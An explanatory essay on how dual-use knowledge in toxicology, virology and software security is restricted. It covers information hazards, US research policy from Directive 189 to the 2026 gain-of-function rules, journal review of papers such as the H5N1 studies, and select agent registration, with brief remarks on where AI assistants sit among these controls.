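# How toxicology, virology and security professionals restrict dangerous knowledge, and what AI assistants can borrow

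## What makes knowledge dangerous and how access to it can be limited

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Toxicologists need it to treat poisoning, virologists to design vaccines, and security researchers to repair software before criminals break in. Each profession has its own ways of deciding who may have such knowledge, how much, and when. Companies that make AI assistants face the same decision whenever a user asks about a poison, a virus or a software flaw, and they usually know very little about the person asking.

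The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces the phrase "dual use" to the Cold War. It then meant research with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics was the standard example, and the worry was that Western results would reach the Soviet Union. Terrorist attacks in the 1990s turned attention to small groups, and the anthrax letters of 2001 turned it to biology. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) uses the term more broadly, for research done for legitimate purposes whose results people can use for good or harm.

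Nobody can test an antidote against a new toxin without describing the toxin. In 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, one of the toxins most dangerous to humans. They withheld the strain's genetic information because they knew of no antidote at the time. It later emerged that existing antitoxins could block the strain's toxin.

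Vaccine research has the same problem. In 2001, Australian researchers reported creating a strain of mousepox, a virus that infects mice, that killed even vaccinated animals. Some scientists thought the information was valuable for understanding and treating infectious disease. According to the National Academies, others feared that such papers could give terrorists a "roadmap".

In software, the same document can be both useful and harmful. A security researcher who finds a flaw writes a report explaining where it is and how to trigger it. The program's maker needs that information to write a fix, but an attacker can use it to break into the systems of users who haven't installed the fix.

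This broad definition of dual use covers almost everything in biology. A federal advisory board therefore coined a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or security. The wording has since changed, and the 2024 policy, for instance, covered results that could do harm with at most minor modification. In July 2026 the government replaced the DURC policies. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a judgement about consequences.

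### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside falsehoods, though they can also hurt people.

His subdivisions matter in practice because they call for different remedies. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, or just a demonstration that something is possible, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out a fact that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search.

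Locking a database can contain a data hazard, but it can't contain an idea that people have already heard. The Californian researchers withheld the data on their botulinum strain, but they still revealed that the strain existed when they announced it. Attention hazards also weaken a common argument for answering any question whose answer is "already on the internet", because gathering and ranking scattered facts can itself help an attacker.

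But Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also declines to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. The definition therefore identifies a kind of risk, but it isn't enough to decide whether to restrict a given fact.

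The term has since entered American policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists an information hazard among the possible "significant negative societal consequences" of an experiment. Its definitions don't include the term, so researchers and reviewers have to decide what counts.

### Information, materials and skill

Doing harm with a pathogen normally requires information about it, the physical materials, and the hands-on skill to work with them. Most rules govern only one of these.

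The select agent rules, which determine which American institutions and people may hold listed pathogens and toxins, secure physical samples but do not remove published articles from circulation. Similarly, withholding the botulinum sequence did not secure the samples, which needed their own physical protection. The 2026 policy has a similar, deliberate gap. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent, so a design can exist and circulate before the policy's main controls apply.

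Skill is the hardest of the three to regulate, because people carry it with them. Laboratory workers learn by repeating a procedure, failing, and asking colleagues. Bostrom mentions that a company can learn a rival's methods by hiring away its employees. Export law is one of the few kinds of rule that cover skill. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that American export controls can require a licence for passing technology to a foreign national through access, training or collaboration, even if nothing is shipped abroad.

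How much a rule on information can achieve depends on how scarce the necessary materials and skill are. In virology, information, materials and skill can all be hard to get, so a leak of one may not be enough to cause harm. In software, the only materials needed are a computer and a network connection, and people without skill can use an attack program someone else has written, so prevention depends almost entirely on controlling information. Many poisons are kept in kitchens and medicine cabinets, where licensing can't restrict access to them, and the parent of a child who has swallowed one needs the facts immediately.

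### What an access rule can fix, and where it can act

An access rule here means any rule or body that decides who may have a piece of dangerous knowledge, how much of it, and when. The same three decisions appear in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), under which funders could decide the "content, timing, and possibly the extent of distribution" of risky findings.

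Each of these has a weakness. A rule that sets only *what* is shared treats the physician and the poisoner alike. By leaving the sequence out, the Californian researchers denied it to antitoxin developers as well as to everyone else, unless they shared it privately. A rule that sets only *who* gets access depends on how well people are vetted, and does little to control what an approved person later passes on. Setting *when* information is shared helps if something useful happens during the wait, such as the release of a software patch. Otherwise it mostly postpones the argument. In 2005 a US health official objected to a paper that modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal delayed publication, representatives of both sides met, and the National Academy of Sciences then published the article as originally accepted, with a commentary.

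Rules can also restrict knowledge at different stages. The earliest is before the work begins, when a funder can refuse the money or ask for a different experiment. If that succeeds, the dangerous result is never produced, so nobody has to guard it. But the funder has to predict what the work will produce, and the 2024 policy acknowledges that life-science research "can produce unanticipated results".

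An editor can read the actual findings at publication, but by then it is late. A National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink noted that researchers have often shared much of their work with colleagues and at scientific meetings before they submit it. The committee therefore wanted review at the earliest stages, but it still saw a use for another check at publication, which gives results their widest audience. Because careers depend on publishing, everyone involved also has a strong reason not to impose restrictions at this last step.

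The third place to limit access is the data store. Scientists can publish an article while keeping the underlying sequences or measurements in a database that releases them only to approved applicants. General readers can still follow the paper's argument, but people who need the details have to show that need, fill out paperwork and wait.

The last place to limit access is the point of use, where someone calls a poison line, opens a design tool or types a question. Whoever answers can consider what this person wants today, which no funder or editor can do. But they control only one source, and if the same facts are available elsewhere, refusing delays a determined attacker a little and may delay an honest professional just as much.

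An AI assistant sits at this last point. It answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language, using a large model that its maker has trained on a great deal of text. The maker can limit the assistant in training, by removing hazardous material from that text or by teaching the model to decline certain requests. It can add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. It can also set permissions by account, so that users whose identity and purpose it has checked meet fewer restrictions. Training and classifiers mainly determine *what* the assistant provides, while account permissions determine *who* can get it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can run their own copies without its classifiers or account checks, leaving only the limits from training.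 An assistant also makes the division between information and skill less clear because, unlike a textbook, it can respond when a reader describes a step that went wrong.

### The American default: classify it or leave it open

A much older way for governments to restrict dangerous knowledge is to make it secret. In the 1980s, the United States decided to use no other restriction on most university science.

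The background was a dispute over Soviet access to American research. Officials had used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Physics Today reported that several professional societies protested and that a few practiced a kind of self-censorship. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a minor part.

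In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary work and industrial development. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, agencies must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

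That leaves only two options, with nothing in between, as Physics Today observed. The magazine also noted a loophole in the periodic reviews, which allow an agency to consider classifying a project already in progress.

The exception for statutes is important because it leaves room for the select agent rules and export controls. Export law broadly follows the directive by exempting research intended for publication, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Scientists who publish a conclusion but agree to withhold the details, a compromise that a careful virologist might prefer, may therefore weaken their claim to the exemption, a legal risk they would avoid by publishing everything. The U.S. government acknowledged in a footnote to its 2012 policy that restricting publication could have consequences under export law.

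After the attacks of 2001, some agencies tried to create a category between classified and open research by restricting findings as "sensitive but unclassified". The law firm Hogan Lovells (2003) noted that this was in tension with a federal presumption that unclassified basic research should be free of government controls.

Neither classification nor open publication suits biology well. Classifying a finding about vaccine failure would hide it from most of the people who make vaccines and treat patients, many of them abroad, while publishing it would make it available to everyone. The 2012 policy offered few options in between. If milder measures could not contain the risk, an agency could classify the work, withhold funding, or ask the researchers to redact their paper. Only redaction would let colleagues see part of the result, and the researchers were free to refuse.

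Scientists and editors had to decide for themselves what to withhold. The Fink committee endorsed both Directive 189 and self-governance by the scientific community. Editors of major life-science journals jointly declared that some information is too dangerous to publish, but admitted they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". In 2017 the National Academies still found no agreed guidelines for when a journal should alter or reject a paper containing such information.

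The directive explains less about the other two professions. A security researcher at a private company usually has no federal grant, and a poison specialist advising a hospital is not producing research. Neither profession had such a federal default, so they based their customs on what vendors, hospitals and callers needed.

Directive 189 is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concludes that its framework has largely persisted, and that newer security rules for federal research mostly examine researchers' foreign relationships and behaviour instead of controlling information. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) continues this approach, with automated vetting of research proposals and a promise to roll back over-classification. Mayer Brown nevertheless sees pressure on the directive's premise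 that openness is a strategic advantage.

The 2026 life-science policy adds to that pressure. For research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work, safeguards can include telling journal publishers before submitting a manuscript, and "other information sharing management". These safeguards restrict federally funded science without classifying it, which the 1985 text rules out unless a statute allows it. The policy rests partly on a 2023 appropriations law, which may meet that condition. Once the manuscript is finished, however, the U.S. government only suggests that editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and the journal still decides whether to publish.

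## How journals and funders review dual-use research

Journal editors must decide how to handle papers about dangerous pathogens, usually with little legal guidance. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose 16 journals include the *Journal of Virology*, has developed a procedure for such papers and offers it to other publishers as a model. Funders face a similar decision much earlier, when a dangerous result is only a possibility.

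### A manuscript at the American Society for Microbiology

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) developed its dual-use review partly because a federal panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), asked journals and editors to share responsibility for risky findings. The NSABB had coined the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). ASM responded in 2007 by adding questions to its reviewer form, as Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues (2015) recount in an editorial.

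*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps a manuscript now goes through. Software searches it for words and phrases of concern, including the names of select agents (pathogens and toxins on a US government list). Separately, people review it using a fixed set of questions. If either check raises a concern, the paper goes to the journal's editor-in-chief, who may pass it to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

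The July 2022 version of the American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist* has eight biosecurity questions. One is whether the paper focuses on a select agent. The other seven are whether the experiments made a pathogen more virulent, helped it evade the immune response, helped it resist a useful drug, made it more stable or easier to spread, changed the hosts or tissues it can infect, brought back an eradicated or extinct agent, or made a host population more susceptible. These questions are meant to catch exceptions to a default of openness, and editors also use the checklist to confirm that the authors say where readers can find any new sequence data.

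Suppose a team submits a paper in which a common hospital bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. The bacterium isn't a select agent, so a search for listed names would miss it, but the editor would still have to answer yes to the question about drug resistance. Doctors need to know how resistance arises, and papers about it are routine, so a yes can only prompt a review by someone more senior. The editor-in-chief might clear the paper quickly or, if the bacterium now resisted every available drug, send it to the committee.

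A search for names can also flag harmless work, such as a paper on a new anthrax vaccine. In *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), ASM's chief executive, Stefano Bertuzzi, wrote that lists are static and encourage "box-checking", and urged the government to judge projects by their risk instead. The society can hold that view and still search for select agents, because a mistaken match at a journal takes an editor some time to read, while a badly drawn list in a regulation can delay a laboratory's work for months.

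Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*, an account of a January 2011 meeting between editors and the NSABB, lists four options for an editor handling a flagged paper: publish it unchanged, remove the harmful details, publish it with a commentary that puts it in context, or reject it. According to Gordon and colleagues, ASM has never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it has published some with editorials.

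That record could mean that dangerous papers are very rare. ASM told the White House that "much less" than 1% of American projects on pathogens need additional oversight. The record could also mean that editors find it too hard to reject a paper. Data on papers that editors rejected or changed over dual-use concerns might settle the question, but the National Academies noted in 2017 that nobody collects such data across journals.

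According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, journal editors almost always publish worrying gain-of-function papers in full. However, they usually ask the authors to add more detail about their safety and security measures, and often publish an accompanying editorial on the scientific value of the work.

### Other journals

The principle behind these reviews dates from 2003, when 32 editors at a scientific meeting in Denver issued a joint statement on dangerous information. They promised to handle security questions responsibly and urged journals to develop ways to review sensitive papers. They wrote that an editor should change a paper or decline to publish it if it would do more harm than good. Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, said in The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, "It can't be done by one country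 alone."

The same statement committed journals to publishing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce an experiment. But those details are often the ones a cautious editor would want to remove, and the statement included no rule for deciding when to do so. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow complained in a journal letter that year that it lacked the necessary guidelines.

Journals were slow to write their own dual-use policies. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences contacted a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, about twelve (7.7%) had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts but had never heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think that a dual-use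 policy meant using two methods of peer review.

In an online survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, about three quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider biosecurity risks, but there was little agreement on how. None of the editors reported ever refusing a submission on biosecurity grounds.

That last finding is weak evidence of how editors handle the dual-use papers they recognise, because only 11 of the 127 had any experience with biosecurity review, and most of the others had never had to choose. Eleven people are too few to establish a pattern. The survey is better evidence of how seldom editors recognise such papers.

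Policies on dual-use research have since become more common. Roughly half of leading life-science journals now have one, compared with 22% of AI journals. Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, sets out its policy in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Its editors may take expert advice or order a separate peer review of the misuse risk alone. If the risk outweighs the benefit, they decline the paper, though the publisher expects this to happen "only very rarely". Authors subject to national rules must say so and name the authority that approved the work.

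Springer Nature differs from ASM mainly in how a review begins. ASM puts every manuscript through a search and a set of questions, while Springer Nature reserves the right to seek advice where it believes concerns may arise, so someone has to notice the problem first. Springer Nature's policy also covers chemical and nuclear threats, which a microbiology publisher rarely sees, and allows it to correct, retract or remove an article after publication. These changes might keep dangerous information from readers who haven't found the article yet, but they don't affect copies people have already saved.

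The editors at the 2011 meeting also discussed whether all journals should share a single policy, and almost all of them agreed that this would be problematic. By September 2025, opinion had shifted somewhat. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, a report on a meeting with publishers and editors, calls for more consistency in how journals assess dual-use papers and notes that journals still define dual-use research differently.

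### The H5N1 papers

The NSABB can only advise. In 2005 it reviewed a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The board approved publication but suggested changes to the text. *Science* published the paper without making the changes and ran an editorial alongside it.

Six years later the NSABB had a harder case. Two teams funded by the US government, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, had found mutations that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. They submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*. Public health agencies could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but someone else might use them to make a dangerous virus. In late 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the papers without certain details, and to give those details only to people who could show they needed them.

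This compromise was sensible but hard to carry out, because nobody had the job of deciding who needed to know. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was both able and willing to control distribution. Somebody would have had to check applicants from many countries, perhaps during an outbreak, and stop them from passing the details on.

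Under the 1985 US directive on fundamental research, the government could classify the papers or leave them unrestricted. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls classification impractical in this case because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified environment. Export controls were the only other legal route to a redacted paper.

Both teams then revised their manuscripts, and the board met again in March 2012. This time it backed publishing the American team's paper unanimously and the Dutch team's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared that year.

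It's hard to say how much the revisions persuaded the board and how much the lack of a workable alternative did. Once restricted distribution had proved impossible, the practical choice was between publishing the papers and suppressing them, and six members still voted against publishing one of them. Selective sharing of research results may still work, but the case shows that someone has to set up a system for it before a dangerous paper arrives. Some databases of pathogen data now try to do this.

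The board had objected that a detailed paper might help someone make a similar virus on purpose, but many scientists and security experts objected because they didn't think the experiments were safe. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) describes a debate that had largely moved from biosecurity (deliberate misuse) to biosafety (accidents). An editor can do almost nothing to prevent an accident, because the lab already has the virus by the time the paper arrives. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, citing both kinds of risk.

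### A sequence withheld and released from its reason

The clearest example of editors and authors carrying out a redaction came in 2013, when the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new strain of the botulism bacterium and its toxin after the authors agreed to remove the sequence data.

This case was easier to handle than the H5N1 one. The researchers themselves wanted to withhold the sequence, so no one had to overrule them. They worked at a single state health department, and the sensitive material was separate data that an editor could remove without rewriting the argument. The secrecy could also end once existing antitoxins turned out to work, because there was no longer a reason for it.

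The redaction guarded against a smaller danger than it had seemed, but it was a reasonable decision given what the researchers knew in 2013. Only antitoxin research could end the secrecy, so a journal that redacts such a paper has to make sure that the people doing that research can still get what they need.

*Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2014) describes a conflict for journals between the benefits of free access to data and the need to prevent misuse. The botulinum papers resolved this conflict for a while because both the danger and the remedy were specific. With H5N1, nobody could name a test result or a date after which the details would be safe to publish.

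### Review before the experiment

British funders were among the first to review grant applications for misuse risks. Two public research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, began doing so in 2005. But *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that reviewers said little in public about how they assessed applications, which made it hard for others to learn from them.

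The United States built its own system in stages. In March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, the government told federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The list included bird flu and the bacterium that causes anthrax (ClearanceJobs, 2012). A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a formal role in these reviews. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, for instance, instructs researchers to submit a project for institutional review as soon as it meets any one of three criteria. In 2017 the government added separate guidance for work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

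A short list is easy to apply, but it misses dangers that aren't on it. In May 2024 the US government published a broader policy that combined the earlier ones. COGR, an association of American research institutions, said it "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and kinds of experiment that need review. A researcher who thought a project might fall into either of two regulated categories had to settle the question with their institution's review committee. The institution then sent the paperwork to the funder.

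The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. On May 7 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, withdrew its instructions for applying the policy. The agency also announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would take no new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. It told the scientists it already funded to look for such work in their own projects.

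A second notice followed in June. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and would suspend all other such work at least until the new policy was in place. The broad definition covered any research that made an infectious agent or toxin "with the potential to cause disease" more harmful or easier to transmit.

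The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. The U.S. government now refuses to fund research that has any of seven outcomes, or a substantial risk of one, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes closely match the seven questions about results on ASM's checklist, so a laboratory can now lose its funding over a result that would lead an editor to ask for a second opinion, if the consequences look serious enough. One of the outcomes is the reconstruction of an extinct pathogen, so the 1918 influenza work that the NSABB cleared for publication in 2005 belongs to a category that federal agencies may no longer support.

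Before applying for federal money, researchers must state in writing whether their project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research or could turn into it. If it does or could, they assess its risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. If a funder is seriously considering the project, they also write a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. A single government-wide review body then advises the funder, ideally within 90 days. Each year, the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no concern, to catch any that are wrong.

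Under the policy, a laboratory must also stop work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours if an unexpected result means the work might meet the definition of banned research. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. This gives them a strong reason to report surprises, but also a reason to avoid subjects in which surprises are likely, which could include the study of how new diseases emerge.

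ASM had asked for a system based on risk rather than lists, and in a sense it got one. But in its 2023 letter it had also asked for precise definitions and a 30-day turnaround, warning that slow review could have "the same restrictive effect as a ban". The new policy allows 90 days, except for emergencies and projects critical to national security. The society objected, and one of its officers, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness."

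Some supporters of stricter oversight were uneasy too. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy's purpose was to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

The projects already on hold give some support to the complaint about breadth. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which kills many people but spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and some of the others involved antibodies. A project can be worth checking even if it is unlikely to start a pandemic, but more than a year is a long time to hold up research for a check.

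It is unclear how long the pause on flagged projects will last. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them on hold until the agency issues its own instructions. The policy gave funders 120 days to issue instructions, a deadline that passed on November 17, though another passage allows 180. NIH does not appear to have published its instructions by early December. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. The old DURC policies are gone and the new system isn't fully running, so for now the pause is the main rule for the projects it covers.

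### Preprints and second attempts

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, and no funder or journal has to approve it. Preprint servers do carry out some checks. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, has described a basic screening that includes looking for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. This process is much lighter than ASM's, which involves reviewers' questions and an expert committee. The main attraction of preprints is speed, and sending every worrying paper to a committee would slow them down.

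In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* called on preprint servers to adopt and publish dual-use policies, and pointed out that traditional microbiology journals already had screening procedures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, fast sharing let vaccine developers start work as soon as Chinese researchers released the genome of the virus. More people would have died under a slower system. But speed also removes a chance to ask whether a result needs more care before it is shared. The WHO report on the 2025 meeting, which a preprint publisher attended, treats alternative publication routes as a weakness in the current arrangements.

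Authors can also take a rejected paper to another journal, since a refusal binds only the journal that makes it. At the 2011 meeting, editors discussed whether to warn each other about papers they had refused as too dangerous, and left it to be decided case by case. Many of them advised against contacting the author's employer unless they had evidence of misconduct such as fabrication or plagiarism.

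Screening may make dangerous research slightly easier to find. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal on an online forum to screen papers for dual-use risks, acknowledges that papers rejected by careful outlets might gather at a less careful one, which would show people seeking dangerous findings where to start. This is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard. The proposal still concludes that the benefits outweigh this risk, and the problem remains mostly hypothetical because so few refusals are on record.

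### Is publication too late?

Critics of journal review object to its timing, which had also worried the Fink committee, and say it has little effect. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* calls biosecurity reviews inadequate because journals and reviewers rarely reject anything. It recommends making access to sensitive data more traceable, bringing in experts from other fields and publishing the reviewers' comments alongside the paper.

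Journal editors mostly agree with their critics about when review should happen. They had asked for more review at earlier stages well before the government tightened its rules, and in its 2023 letter, ASM repeated that risky projects need attention "well before the time of publication". Editors defend rejecting so few papers on the grounds that openness also protects people. Springer Nature's policy, for example, notes the widespread view that open science alerts society to threats and helps it defend against them. That argument is strongest when a defence is possible and many people could help build it, and weaker for a detailed method that few defenders need.

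Early review can also miss risks. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* points out that many concerns arise or become apparent only when scientists write up their results for publication. Funders also can't control work they don't pay for. A drug company, for example, funded the Canadian laboratory that synthesised horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. The American government concedes in its 2026 policy that it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. For privately funded work, a journal may be the first outside body with any power to ask for changes. In both the horsepox and H5N1 cases, the reviewers ultimately decided in favour of publication.

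The check at publication is worth keeping, but it is a poor place to stop a finding altogether, because the experiment has already happened and another journal may take the paper. Withholding a specific piece of data is more realistic, as the botulinum papers showed. Colleagues who heard a conference talk may know what a team found without having the full sequence or protocol, so an editor can still withhold those details. This works best if the authors agree, the people who need the data can get it another way, and the full version isn't already on a preprint server.

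## How select agent rules screen institutions and people

Before a scientist in the United States can study Ebola virus, the select agent rules require the university to register its laboratory, government inspectors to visit, and the FBI to check the scientist's records. Unlike the conditions attached to federal grants, these rules also bind companies that pay for their own research.

Congress created the present system in 2002, the year after the anthrax letters. An earlier rule had required laboratories to register if they shipped or received dangerous agents, but not if they only stored them. The 2002 law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires the health secretary to keep a list of such agents. The secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. The list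 includes smallpox, plague and ricin. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps a second list of threats to animals and plants, and it runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### From application to renewal

An institution applies to the Federal Select Agent Program by naming the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. Inspectors visit to check these details before the programme issues a certificate. The programme's annual report for 2024, the latest with full figures, lists 230 registered institutions. About a third are academic, and most of the rest belong to state, local or federal government. The programme approved seven new institutions that year, including one that had applied in 2019. The applicant may have caused some of that delay, since a laboratory has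 to fix any problems the inspectors find.

Every institution must also appoint a responsible official. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the current text of the regulations, requires this person to have the authority to act for the institution and to be physically present there. The official arranges yearly internal inspections and tells staff how to report concerns anonymously to the government. If the official leaves, the institution must notify the programme immediately and can keep using its agents only if it appoints another approved person.

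Each person also needs government approval before having access to a select agent. The regulations count someone as having access if they have the agent or are able to get it, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it. Cleaners and repair workers can work without approval, but an approved person must stay with them the whole time they are somewhere they might be able to reach an agent.

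Approval depends on a security risk assessment, in which a specialist group at the FBI searches records electronically. The group looks for "restricted persons", a category that Congress defined in criminal law. It includes people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also includes anyone a court has found mentally incompetent or committed to an institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The government must refuse all of them. It may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of involvement with a violent organisation or of working for a foreign power. Applicants can appeal, and an approval lasts at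 most three years.

A certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. A laboratory with permission to develop a plague vaccine can't start on a second pathogen, or on a different kind of plague project, until the programme amends its certificate. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed the description of an existing project. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors rely on. The select agent rules overlap with the dual-use policies for funders on these experiments. The programme received two requests for them in 2024 and approved both.

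The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and can inspect without notice. In 2025 final reports took an average of 19 days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026), even though a lapse in government funding limited its work for 43 days. After an investigation, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, criticised safety flaws in approved laboratories and a lack of independent oversight, The Scientist reported. CDC and USDA both run laboratories that handle select agents, so the programme sometimes inspects its own parent agency.

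Transferring a select agent requires advance approval, and the recipient must be registered. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, and institutions cancelled 47 of them before shipping. About a third of the approved transfers involved unregistered senders. Some of these were imports, and the others came from laboratories that had found a select agent in a sample from a patient or an animal.

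The regulations let unregistered diagnostic laboratories test patient samples because a hospital doesn't know that a patient has plague until someone tests the blood. The laboratory must secure the sample, report the result, and then destroy the agent or send it to a registered institution, in most cases within seven days. Small amounts of some toxins are also exempt. A neuroscientist who uses a little tetrodotoxin to block nerve signals doesn't have to register, but the supplier must record the buyer's identity and reason for needing the toxin, and report anything suspicious.

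Everyone, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release. A release is an incident that exposes a worker or lets an agent out of its primary containment. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the institution found the ninth item. None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases, and 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up worked there. Most exposures therefore happened where staff were testing an unknown sample and a background check would have made no difference.

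An institution must renew its registration at least every three years. If it breaks the rules, the programme can put it on a voluntary improvement plan, suspend or revoke its certificate, refer it for a fine, or notify the FBI. In 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no certificates, and it referred one institution for possible fines over its inventory and records. The law allows much heavier penalties, including up to five years in prison for a person who has an agent without registration and up to ten for a restricted person who has one.

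### Extra checks for Tier 1 agents

In 2010 President Obama ordered the health and agriculture departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. These became Tier 1, which includes anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. The most recent revision added Nipah virus, which can spread between people and kills at least 40% of patients by most estimates. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had permission for at least one Tier 1 agent.

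The main addition for people is that the employer must assess each person's suitability before they get access and keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions that could make them or their colleagues unsafe to work with the agent. The building also needs more protection, including at least three security barriers and an intrusion alarm. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus must hold a Top Secret clearance.

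A suitability assessment can pick up problems that the FBI's records search can't, because the search finds only what a court, an immigration office or another agency has already written down. A supervisor, for example, might notice that someone has started drinking heavily or has been making threats. But the assessment depends on people speaking up. A scientist with depression may worry that admitting it will end their career, and their friends in the laboratory may share that worry. The regulations also let each institution design its own procedures, so some assessments are probably much more thorough than others.

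### What 18 refusals can tell us

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. During the year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. That is roughly four refusals per thousand decisions, but the rate is imprecise because the programme doesn't report how many people the FBI assessed, and one person can receive approvals at several institutions. Each of the previous nine years also had between 10 and 30 refusals.

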